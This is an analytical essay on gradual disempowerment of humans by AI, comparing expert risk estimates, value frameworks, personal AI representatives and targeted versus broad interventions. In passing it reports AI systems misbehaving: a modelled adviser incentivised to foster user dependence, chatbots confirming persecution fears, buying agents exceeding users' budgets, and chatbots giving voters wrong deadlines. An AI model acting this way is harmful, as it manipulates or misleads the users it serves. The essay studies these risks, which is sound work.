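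On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic ones. They gave loss of human agency a 5% to 10% chance with pragmatic measures. By these estimates, power centralisation is at most about twice as likely as loss of human agency to cause a catastrophe if such measures are taken.

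These figures do not refute Davidson, because the categories do not match his. "Loss of human agency" includes people becoming dependent on AI or mentally weaker, and does not require every leader to lose power. Power centralisation includes ordinary inequality. A five-year window may also end before a gradual process has gone far. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find severe harm easier to picture for security risks than for slow social change. The fall from 18% to 11% does not show the payoff of any particular measure, since each expert could imagine different policies.

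### What partial losses are worth

The order of the first two rows in the table depends heavily on how bad it is for a few people to hold power. Some people who care about the long-term future would count this harm only if it amounted to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent global tyranny would qualify as an existential catastrophe, but a lasting oligarchy that made the future 10% worse probably would not, so preventing it would have no weight under Maxipok.

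MacAskill and Assadi argue against this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Subscript 1 means the action is taken, and subscript 0 means it isn't. The first part is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

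Their example is a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse by increasing authoritarian control. If the future without it is worth 100, eliminating the risk adds 1 and the increased control subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Under maxipok, the government is still worth creating because only the reduction in extinction risk counts.

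The same arithmetic can raise the payoff of measures against power concentration. Suppose a measure spreads power more widely and makes the surviving future 3% better, while the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe stays at 90%. The expected gain is 2.7 units, the same as from cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points.

Partial losses would matter much less if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One argument for this is that a dictator can spend only so much on personal comfort, so if he were rich enough, even a weak wish to do good would determine how he used the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some selfish wishes, such as wanting to live as long as possible, have no such limit, and that a dictator might act on mistaken moral beliefs, for example by filling the galaxy with temples to his god.

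The future's value could also fall almost anywhere between the extremes if groups with different values divide up resources in space according to their power at the time. Broader human influence could then be valuable even if it only changed each group's share. In Davidson's story, people who insist on truthful AI could still do some good with their 1% if they controlled it separately, but they might get nothing if a vote decided how all the resources were used.

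Under this argument, partial losses matter greatly only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century. An oligarchy that fell after 30 years could do terrible harm to the people living under it, but would occupy only a tiny share of a very long future.

### Is a handover always a loss?

Davidson also questions whether losing control would be bad in itself. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could govern better. Keeping people in charge might then be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If he is right, a measure that keeps humans in charge could have a negative payoff.

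In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand authority to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written a few days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".

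Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will to AI. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have long said that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

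Davidson judges a handover by the quality of the resulting decisions, while Amodei also cares about who has the right to make them. This difference matters most for the third row of the table. On Amodei's view, a rich but politically powerless population has lost something important even if AI governs it well, whereas Davidson's view allows that it may be better off.

Amodei distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In life-critical cases, "we really want to turn it over", he told The New York Times in February, according to The Straits Times. That fits the distinction, but the boundary is hard to draw in practice. In an interview published by RAND in June 2026, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux said that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything.

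The executives' statements are weak evidence about what is good for humanity, since they run competing companies and talk of ceding control can provoke political opposition. Davidson's argument also requires strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned. If people can replace an AI system that turns out badly, they can get much of the benefit of delegation without relying entirely on that evidence. Measures that preserve this ability have some payoff whether or not Davidson is right, whereas a permanent ban on delegation could do harm if he is.

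### Measuring the loss

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for disempowerment in ordinary AI use. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They rated three risks as absent, mild, moderate or severe: that a conversation might distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's own value judgements, or lead to actions that did not fit the person's values.

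Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot confirmed elaborate fears of persecution. The severe forms of the other two dangers were rarer. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

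These rates have a wide margin of error. The AI ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe would be enough to produce the whole 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because a user who acts on bad advice may never return to say so.

In a separate analysis of user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This suggests that people do not reliably reject such material at first, which matters for Davidson's claim that human demand would keep culture healthy. But a quick rating cannot show whether users later regret the conversation or whether others learn from their mistakes. The study also cannot show who controls the economy or the state, and someone could have healthy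 conversations with a chatbot and still lose her job and political influence.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to ask which coalitions are decisive, meaning powerful enough to settle a matter. Human agency can shrink in three ways: fewer humans take part, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems choose which options reach the humans. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

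In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority, for example, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten possible coalitions of three, all human. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is still entirely human. Six contain two humans and one AI system, and three contain one human and both AI systems. But if the committee keeps its five human members and an AI system removes 98 of 100 options before they vote, all ten coalitions are still entirely human, even though they can choose between only two options.

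In the end state of the model, a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a few humans, which would mean power concentration, or only AI systems, which would mean that all humans had lost influence. Measurements of this kind could show which outcome is approaching and help estimate its probability. They cannot show how bad it would be for people, because they record only who decides.

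Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, does put a value on the loss, though only for one person and one AI adviser. He considers a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, then stops checking, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. His index has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for helpful advice

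Displacement is the harm from being in the position that past advice has led the person to. The lost guarantee is how much less the person can be sure of achieving from that position because some of their behaviour now follows the adviser. The credit reflects how much better the actual advice is than the worst advice the adviser could give.

In Oberman's numerical example, an AI adviser earns reward when its user approves. A message that encourages dependence loses it 0.1 units of approval now. If the user starts out fully independent, the message makes 1% of their behaviour follow the advice, which earns the adviser an extra 0.01 units in each later round, with future gains discounted by 5% a round. The extra approval is worth about 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, but about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more. A memory wipe every 15 rounds would remove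 the incentive to encourage dependence, but it would not repair any damage from earlier advice.

Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't estimate how much harm real assistants do. His guarantees also cover one relationship at a time, not a whole society, and the model leaves out the gradual loss of unused skills. The index does make the choice between Davidson's and Amodei's views explicit. If half of a person's behaviour follows an adviser who always recommends what that person would have chosen anyway, the credit cancels the lost guarantee and the index is zero. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would leave out the credit and count the lost guarantee in full.

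## Sufficiency: how much personal AI representatives would solve

Sufficiency, the s in the leverage formula, is the share of a problem that would disappear if a measure fully succeeded, regardless of how likely it is to succeed. AI representatives are a good test case because their supporters disagree about how much they would solve. Greenblatt thinks they would resolve most of the concern about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, whose paper recommended them, thinks they would help but fall well short of a solution.

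An estimate of sufficiency depends on what counts as full success. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance of giving everyone a loyal but mediocre AI representative, which would remove 10% of the risk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of giving everyone one as capable as any corporation's, which would remove 80%. The expected reduction in risk is 5% for the first version and 4% for the second. Combining the 50% chance with the 80% benefit gives 40%, which is at least eight times either figure. This mistake is easy to make because "AI representatives for all" could mean either version.

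### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt has the demanding version in mind. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he imagines that every human has a representative that is both aligned to that person and competitive with other AI. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People still hold power, such as money to invest, shares in companies and votes in elections.
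2. An aligned representative could show a person how to use that power well, or use it directly on the person's instructions.
3. It could also warn of a coming loss, for instance when a company is slipping out of its shareholders' control or a democracy out of its voters'.
4. Representatives could arrive before people lose their power, and be about as capable as the AI that others use.
5. People would therefore keep their power, and most of the concern would be resolved.

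On the fourth premise, Greenblatt himself finds it "somewhat unclear" whether good advisers could exist before much of the disempowerment has happened, though he thinks people could speed up their development. He hopes mandatory interoperability would help and accepts that representatives would need restrictions against misuse.

Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that people would keep the power they have now, so someone who has almost none would still have almost none.

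### Copying better-placed actors

Greenblatt expects people with AI representatives to "strategy steal", which means copying what better-placed actors do with their resources. An investment fund with expert staff might earn 7% a year while an amateur with $10,000 earns 4%. With an AI adviser as good as the fund's staff, the amateur could buy the same investments and also earn 7%. The fund would still be much richer, but the amateur's share of total wealth would stop shrinking.

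This fails when a strategy works only on a large scale. Kulveit answered Greenblatt in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. One reader of that post cited *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* for the claim that large fortunes grow faster than small ones. Suppose ordinary savers own 40% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while the rich own 60% and earn 7%. If everyone reinvests everything, the ordinary savers' share falls to about 27% in 30 years, even with excellent advice throughout.

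Copying a strategy also requires the money or bargaining power to carry it out. A person who has lost her wages and lives on her savings cannot reinvest all her returns, as a billionaire can. A single customer cannot win a tax cut by threatening to move, as a company can by threatening to move its headquarters.

### Corporations and states would have AI too

Kulveit's main objection is that corporations and states would also gain from AI. As an illustration, he supposes that people now hold 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. He thinks it would be strange to expect AI systems loyal to private individuals but none loyal to the AI companies or the US government.

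To extend his illustration with invented multipliers, suppose AI multiplies the influence of corporations and states by ten but only doubles the influence of individuals. Individuals then have 60 × 2 = 120 units and the institutions have 40 × 10 = 400, so the individuals' share is 120 out of 520, or 23%.

| Personal representatives | Multiplier for individuals | Multiplier for corporations and states | Individuals' share | Part of the loss prevented |
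|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 13% | 0% |
| Weak | 2 | 10 | 23% | 21% |
| Nearly equal | 8 | 10 | 55% | 88% |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 60% | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the problem representatives would solve, if influence is all that matters. Individuals keep a majority of influence only while the factor by which AI multiplies institutions' influence is less than 1.5 times the factor for individuals. Kulveit's view resembles the second row. He says that representatives help "at the margin", and he prefers a world with them to one in which only corporations and states have such help. Greenblatt assumes something close to the bottom row when he calls representatives competitive. If the second row is nearer the truth, representatives have about a fifth of the leverage he supposes.

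Big companies already have better lawyers than most people who sue them. Kulveit thinks AI would increase this advantage, because today's company lawyers are human and another human can sometimes outsmart them. In his example of the future, a person's cheap model faces a much newer corporate model running with as much computing power as it can use, and he expects the person to lose.

He also thinks corporations would gain more than individuals from the same technology. A human brain is well suited to running one person's life but badly suited to running a corporation, which has to divide its thinking among many employees and loses information between them. AI could remove much of that disadvantage.

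Even if their AI systems were equally capable, a corporation could coordinate better than individuals. Its systems can share information and pursue one strategy, whereas millions of personal representatives serve people who want different things. Another reader replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. For example, they could commit their users to a boycott that begins only once half a million others have joined, so nobody has to go first. But this works best when people already agree on what they want, and a corporation can give all its systems the same goal from the start.

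Another reply is that institutions have human owners. One reader asked Kulveit why companies would act in ways that are catastrophic for their shareholders, who would presumably have good advisers of their own. This is a better answer to the fear that all humans lose influence than to the fear of power concentration, because well-advised shareholders might keep control of their companies while everyone without shares lost out.

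### Bargaining between unequal AI systems

Kulveit concedes that nobody has a good theory of how differences in AI capability affect the deals AI systems reach. His research group tried to study this experimentally but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Other researchers have since produced some evidence.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents interviewed the employees, then negotiated without consulting them. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

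The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial, since the median price was only $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when the weaker model was the seller and $65 when the stronger one was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by the stronger model. This is a problem for Greenblatt's third premise, because someone whose representative keeps losing by a little may need that same representative to warn them. But the market was small and friendly, and Anthropic did not design the experiment to study why people failed to notice.

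*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models in price negotiations over cars, electronics and property. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the weakest model was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 when the weakest model was the seller. If that pattern holds, shops would gain more from better AI than their customers would. Some buying agents also exceeded their users' budgets.

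*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. The largest influence on who gained was how patient each side's instructions told it to be. Capability did not fully determine the results. Replacing one OpenAI buyer with a weaker OpenAI model lowered the buyer's share of the gains only from 37.9% to 35.2%, and in the comparison across companies, a highly capable Alibaba model was the worst seller, keeping 27%.

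Liang and Xu found a much clearer difference in how often a deal lost money for one party. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% for middling models, and none for the best. An adequate representative might therefore protect its user from the worst deals, even if it could not win equal terms. That benefit supports Kulveit's "at the margin" better than Greenblatt's "mostly resolved".

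All these experiments concern trades that either side can refuse. A citizen cannot refuse to deal with a tax office or opt out of a new law, so inequality between representatives could matter more in politics than in shopping. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have agents at all, how good those agents are, and how many they can run. Several weaker agents can sometimes beat a stronger one if they work in different ways, but each extra near-identical copy helps less. A corporation could still run thousands of agents against a person's single assistant.

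*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two possible remedies: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work in a market with many sellers, but not for dealing with a government, because a country has only one. According to the paper, personal agents hold more promise against online platforms, whose power over users they could greatly reduce.

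### Timing, capture and people with nothing to trade

One comment on Greenblatt's post raises three practical objections. The first is that representatives would be too weak to help until it was too late. On this view, as long as the user's own skill matters, governments and corporations can use AI better because they have expert staff working on it full time. Once AI is good enough to make an unskilled user their equal, it is also good enough to replace most workers.

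This objection treats the loss of power as a single event. People could lose their jobs years before their savings or their votes, and a capable representative could help them use what was left. The more frequent model releases that Greenblatt wants would also help. But the objection does show that the useful period may be short and would begin after people had lost some bargaining power.

The second objection is that powerful groups would capture the system. Someone would have to train the representatives to be loyal to their users and pay for computing power for users with no income. A government could demand that every representative put the law above its user, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that the powerful are not one group. Even a president has to win support from rival factions, and some of them might defend an independent system, especially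 if they had strong AI of their own. That makes capture less certain, though the same commenter still expected many parties to try to corrupt the system.

Third, the original commenter asked what a representative could do for a poorly paid worker whom robots have completely replaced. She has nothing that a company wants to buy. In a working democracy, her representative could at least help her vote for people who would tax data centres. In a dictatorship, a poor person has neither money nor a vote that counts. Representatives would therefore solve the least for the people who have most to fear from losing their jobs.

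Another reply to Kulveit's post was that people without power could live well if the AI systems of companies and states cared about them, as pets can live well with humans. This might prevent starvation, but the benefit would come from aligning those systems rather than from personal AI representatives, and people would still be powerless.

### Equal representatives run by the state

Another of Kulveit's readers had already proposed a way to avoid the inequality. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, which the citizen could adapt to his or her own values. The representatives would debate under fixed rules, like members of a parliament. The government would also have to ban privately run representatives, because otherwise rich people would buy more and faster ones, and reckless people would gain an advantage by supervising theirs less.

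The plan would put citizens in the bottom row of the table, at least in relation to one another. It would also make the government the supplier of everyone's political adviser, which is the danger the capture objection describes. A government that could be trusted to run such a system would already have solved much of the problem. Similarly, Kulveit's best guess is that technology alone is insufficient and that people need something like a state "aligned with empowering its citizens".

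A small version of such a parliament exists. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the answers, writes opinions and ranks proposed joint statements. The user can correct any of this later. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Agents that worked from their notes alone produced opinions that were too alike. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745. The average fell to 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the models' own views may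 be influencing the opinions. If so, giving every citizen an equal representative could give much of the influence to whoever trained the model.

### Where preferences come from

Kulveit's second reason for doubt is that culture shapes what people want. His post mentions this only briefly, but he also raised it against Davidson. If AI-made videos persuade someone to want a life of watching more of them, a loyal representative would help him get it. He would keep his money and his vote but use them for aims that did him no good.

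Greenblatt partly anticipates this. His representatives would tell users when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, or might want something else after more thought, unless they asked not to be told. How far representatives should follow their own judgement is an old question in politics. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies to AI the distinction between a delegate, who does what constituents would do themselves, and a trustee, who does what he or she judges best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a speech to his voters in 1774.

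Either choice leaves part of Kulveit's problem unsolved. An AI delegate would carry out whatever preferences the culture had produced, while an AI trustee could resist them only by putting its judgement ahead of the user's, which is itself a loss of human influence.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people divide decisions with AI. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game they could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on their own ideas, and in a third a delegate that traded for them. The same model powered all three. People preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but total gains rose significantly only when they had the delegate. With the adviser and the coach, they often changed or ignored good suggestions.

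People do not always take advice, so it may do less good than its quality would suggest. The delegates also increased gains by 21.6% for players who were not using one, a mildly encouraging sign for coordination between representatives. But everyone could gain from trade in this game, and a contest over political power may leave much less room for mutual gain.

Other users defer to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found people who treated it as an authority and appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. A representative has to encourage these users to think for themselves, while also persuading users who ignore advice to listen.

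### Present assistants as political advisers

Voting is one of the few forms of power that nearly every adult in a democracy holds, so it is a natural test of whether current AI assistants could represent people. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT before the November midterm elections. ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but said it should not tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed for the story, warned that such conversations can make people more confident in their existing leanings without teaching them much.

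Chatbots do not yet answer basic questions about voting reliably. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could make someone miss a deadline or a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three of these questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

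Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website. The large differences between services suggest that companies could fix many of these errors, but looking up a deadline is much easier than noticing that a democracy is failing.

Outside influence on assistants may be harder to fix. NPR also reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to find and repeat. An assistant that is entirely loyal to its user can still pass on the views of whichever campaign does this best. Better-funded groups can produce more of this material, so unequal resources could affect the advice people get even if everyone had the same model.

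Neutrality also conflicts with representation. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, all refused at first. Four then produced lists matched to the user's stated politics after one or two more requests, in some cases because the supposed voter was in a hurry. An elections expert objected that chatbots should not recommend candidates at all. That is a sensible rule for a service that millions of voters use, but choosing candidates who fit a person's aims is part of what Greenblatt wants a representative to do.

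AI companies have begun to write down whom their assistants should serve. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the document that describes how its models should behave. It lists five core values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage close to Greenblatt's idea of an adviser. According to the passage, the model should raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

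However, the model should also be faithful to OpenAI and to developers. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users give instructions subject to both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. This order helps to prevent misuse, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants advice on whether to vote for a tax on AI companies or move to a rival service. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

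## Targeted and broad measures

Greenblatt prefers measures he describes as relatively targeted, and he is sceptical of plans to make people more capable in general. Drago and Laine put much of their hope in such plans. They and Greenblatt disagree partly about how far ahead anyone can see which measures will matter.

The distinction between targeted and broad measures comes from Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). A targeted measure aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad measure relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. An example is better schooling for talented children, who may go on to do many different useful things. Many measures lie between these extremes, and Beckstead puts teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.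 He did not claim to know where the best opportunities lie, and as far as he knew nobody was seriously investigating the question.

### Steps and paths

Beckstead's spectrum mixes two things, which the EA Forum article *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates. One is the number of causal steps between a measure and its result. The other is the number of different causal paths by which the result could come about. Bed nets prevent malaria in three steps (a charity distributes the net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off) and along a single path. Promoting peace could prevent catastrophes along countless paths, each of them long. But a measure can also have many steps and one path, or few steps and many paths. Four measures against disempowerment show the combinations:

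| Measure | Steps | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems owning assets | Few: a legislature passes it and courts enforce it | Few: it keeps property in human hands |
| Mandatory interoperability | Many: a law, technical access, outside developers, better-aligned models, users who switch to them | Few: it works mainly through models that serve their users |
| AI representatives | Few: a person gets one and acts on its advice | Many: savings, votes, contracts, shareholdings |
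| AI tools that make workers more productive | Many: design, adoption, higher output, higher pay, more bargaining power | Many: wages, tax revenue, business ownership, time to pass laws |

The placements are rough, because anyone can split one step into two. Still, adding steps to a path lowers the chance of success, while adding paths raises it. If each step has an 80% chance of going right, a six-step path has a 26% chance of working, compared with 51% for a three-step path. But if a measure has five independent six-step paths, and any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 78%. An indirect measure with many paths can therefore be more likely to succeed than a direct measure with one, as long as the paths are independent.

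### The reader of 1500 and the altruist of 1800

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring something like a telephone and wants people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. Drawing telephone designs would achieve nothing. The reader would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and leave the telephone to people who know more. Beckstead applies this advice only when later generations will want the thing and be vastly better at producing it, and when there is no very effective way to work on it directly now.

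Tomasik's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) contains a similar thought experiment about an altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology, psychology or game theory. If he had bet on one specific issue as the most important for later centuries, he would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one. He might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions for mutually beneficial compromise would matter. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, describes an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse to save humanity from destruction, when he could have helped a little by working, investing or making scientific discoveries.

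The writers who invented these people knew how history turned out. They also disagree about which broad measures are good. Branwen thinks his Englishman should have contributed to economic growth, but Tomasik leaves growth and technology off his list of robustly good things because he is unsure whether faster technology is good on balance. By his standard, spreading AI through the economy is a broad measure but not an especially safe one.

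Research on forecasting gives the case for broad measures some firmer support. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reviews the limited evidence and finds that forecasts get considerably worse as they reach further ahead, which counts against targeting a specific problem long before it arrives. But Tarsney's main worry, that later events may cancel whatever a measure achieves, applies to broad measures too. Suppose civic education raises the chance that a country has honest courts by 10 percentage points, and the effect shrinks by 2% a year. The gain is 3.6 points after 50 years and 1.3 after a century.

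### Ord's replies

*Broad vs. narrow interventions* summarises two replies by the philosopher Toby Ord to the historical argument. In one, he argues that comparisons with earlier centuries mislead, because most of the risk to humanity now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, which an altruist in 1800 could not have worked on.

In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explains why he thinks the danger is new. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of ending it in each century, its chance of lasting this long would have been about 2 in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower, and Ord puts it at no more than roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. He puts the total existential risk for this century at 1 in 6, including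 1 in 10 from AI. The survival record supports the low natural figure well, but the figures for human-made risks are Ord's personal judgement.

Ord also replies that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. If returns are logarithmic and the ratio is 20,000, an extra dollar does as much good in broad work as in targeted work only if doubling the broad effort would achieve 20,000 times as much as doubling the targeted effort. Someone who thinks it would achieve 100 times as much should still give to targeted work.

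This argument is strong against a donation to education in general. It is weaker against a small project to teach judges how AI systems work, which has fairly broad effects but receives little of the money that goes to schools. Ord also does not dismiss every measure that works through many paths. He attributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century to wars between great powers, more than to all natural causes together.

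### A specific cause with diffuse effects

Gradual disempowerment fits Ord's description of a modern risk. Its cause is the replacement of people by AI, and the companies that build the systems are known. The relevant forecasts cover years or decades rather than centuries. Even Tomasik, who doubts that people can guess the right specific issue "more than a few decades out", accepts that a good guess would give high leverage.

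The effects of gradual disempowerment are much more diffuse. They run through wages, taxes, elections and culture, and blocking one of these routes may leave the others open. Commenting on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Laine contrasts work that interrupts a clear sequence of events ending in catastrophe with work that maintains the basic conditions that keep a society healthy, such as the powerful having reasons to want ordinary people to do well. His example is someone deciding in the 1950s whether to resist communism. He thinks resisting was right, even though "freedom is good" was a vague argument and there was no consensus yet that market economies would bring higher living standards. The example shows that a vague aim can be a good one, but it gives little help in choosing between, say, campaign finance reform and a better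 AI tool for nurses.

Beckstead's conditions for leaving a problem to later generations are harder to meet for gradual disempowerment, which weakens the case for broad measures. Leaving the telephone to later generations makes sense because they will want it and be better able to build it. After gradual disempowerment, later generations might have highly capable AI systems but no say in what those systems do. They might not want their influence back, either. Beckstead notes that people whose values have changed may not recognise an earlier generation's problems as problems. Tomasik similarly thinks the biggest danger in leaving hard questions to the future is that whoever answers them may not care about what we care about.

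The paths of a broad measure may also share a weak point. Better education, public awareness and stronger civic groups all help mainly by letting people put pressure on governments and companies. Suppose each of the five paths in the earlier calculation ends with the same step, that institutions still respond to such pressure. If that step has an 80% chance, the measure has a 69% chance of working. Lowering the step's chance to 20% cuts the measure's chance to 17%, and adding more paths could not raise it above 20%. This favours targeted measures that protect the points where people can still apply pressure, such as elections and control of shares, over broad measures that raise human capability in general.

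### Should people plus AI be more productive?

The sharpest dispute over a broad measure concerns complementarity. AI complements people when having more of it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it takes their place. Douglas, in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, thinks the AI industry is aiming for substitutes and wants it to aim for complements. He suggests benchmarks that score a person and an AI system working together, faster interfaces between them, and more research on how using AI affects people. He says companies neglect this because training a model to ask a question at the right moment is harder than training it to make users think it did what they wanted, and because tests with real users are expensive.

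Greenblatt ranks such work low partly because companies already have huge incentives to do it. In an exchange under Douglas's list, he adds that making AI more capable in general is probably the most effective way to make it more helpful to people, and that useful products attract more investment in every kind of AI. He argues that full automation would still arrive quickly, and he doubts that a more productive workforce would be any safer while AI companies kept most of the control.

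Suppose people working with AI would outperform AI alone for six years. Better tools would start this period six months earlier, but they would also bring money and techniques into the industry that end it sooner. If it ends three months earlier, the period lasts six and a quarter years. If it ends nine months earlier, the period lasts five and three-quarter years, and the measure has backfired. Greenblatt expects any gain to be small at best.

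Douglas values even a modest extension of this period because people would be more capable than ever and still needed, making it a crucial time for useful work. He also thinks companies drift towards fully autonomous agents because these are an easy and natural target. If researchers showed companies what else they could build, some of the effort might go elsewhere. He concedes that this could be wrong and that making people more productive may worsen the problem in some ways, but his best guess is that a solution requires it.

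Laine replies in a comment on Greenblatt's post that the direction of technology depends partly on particular people. He thinks computer interfaces would be meaningfully worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived, and that the share of the race towards autonomous, general AI explained by culture and past choices is closer to 50% than 5%. He and Drago also appeal to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much economic knowledge is local, unwritten and hard to centralise. An example is a shop manager's knowledge of which supplier lies about delivery dates. If such knowledge stays valuable, tools that let people apply it with AI could keep them competitive. Greenblatt doubts that local data will give people much of an advantage.

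Another commenter doubts that the industry has much freedom to choose, and has seen the race as far less dependent on anyone's beliefs since companies began their giant increases in computing power. The commenter also thinks that over 99% of AI's value comes from replacing people completely, because real jobs contain a long tail of unusual cases. If a system handles 95% of insurance claims well but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong, the insurer still has to pay a clerk to check them all. The insurer saves a lot only when it no longer needs the clerk, so companies have a strong reason to automate the whole job.

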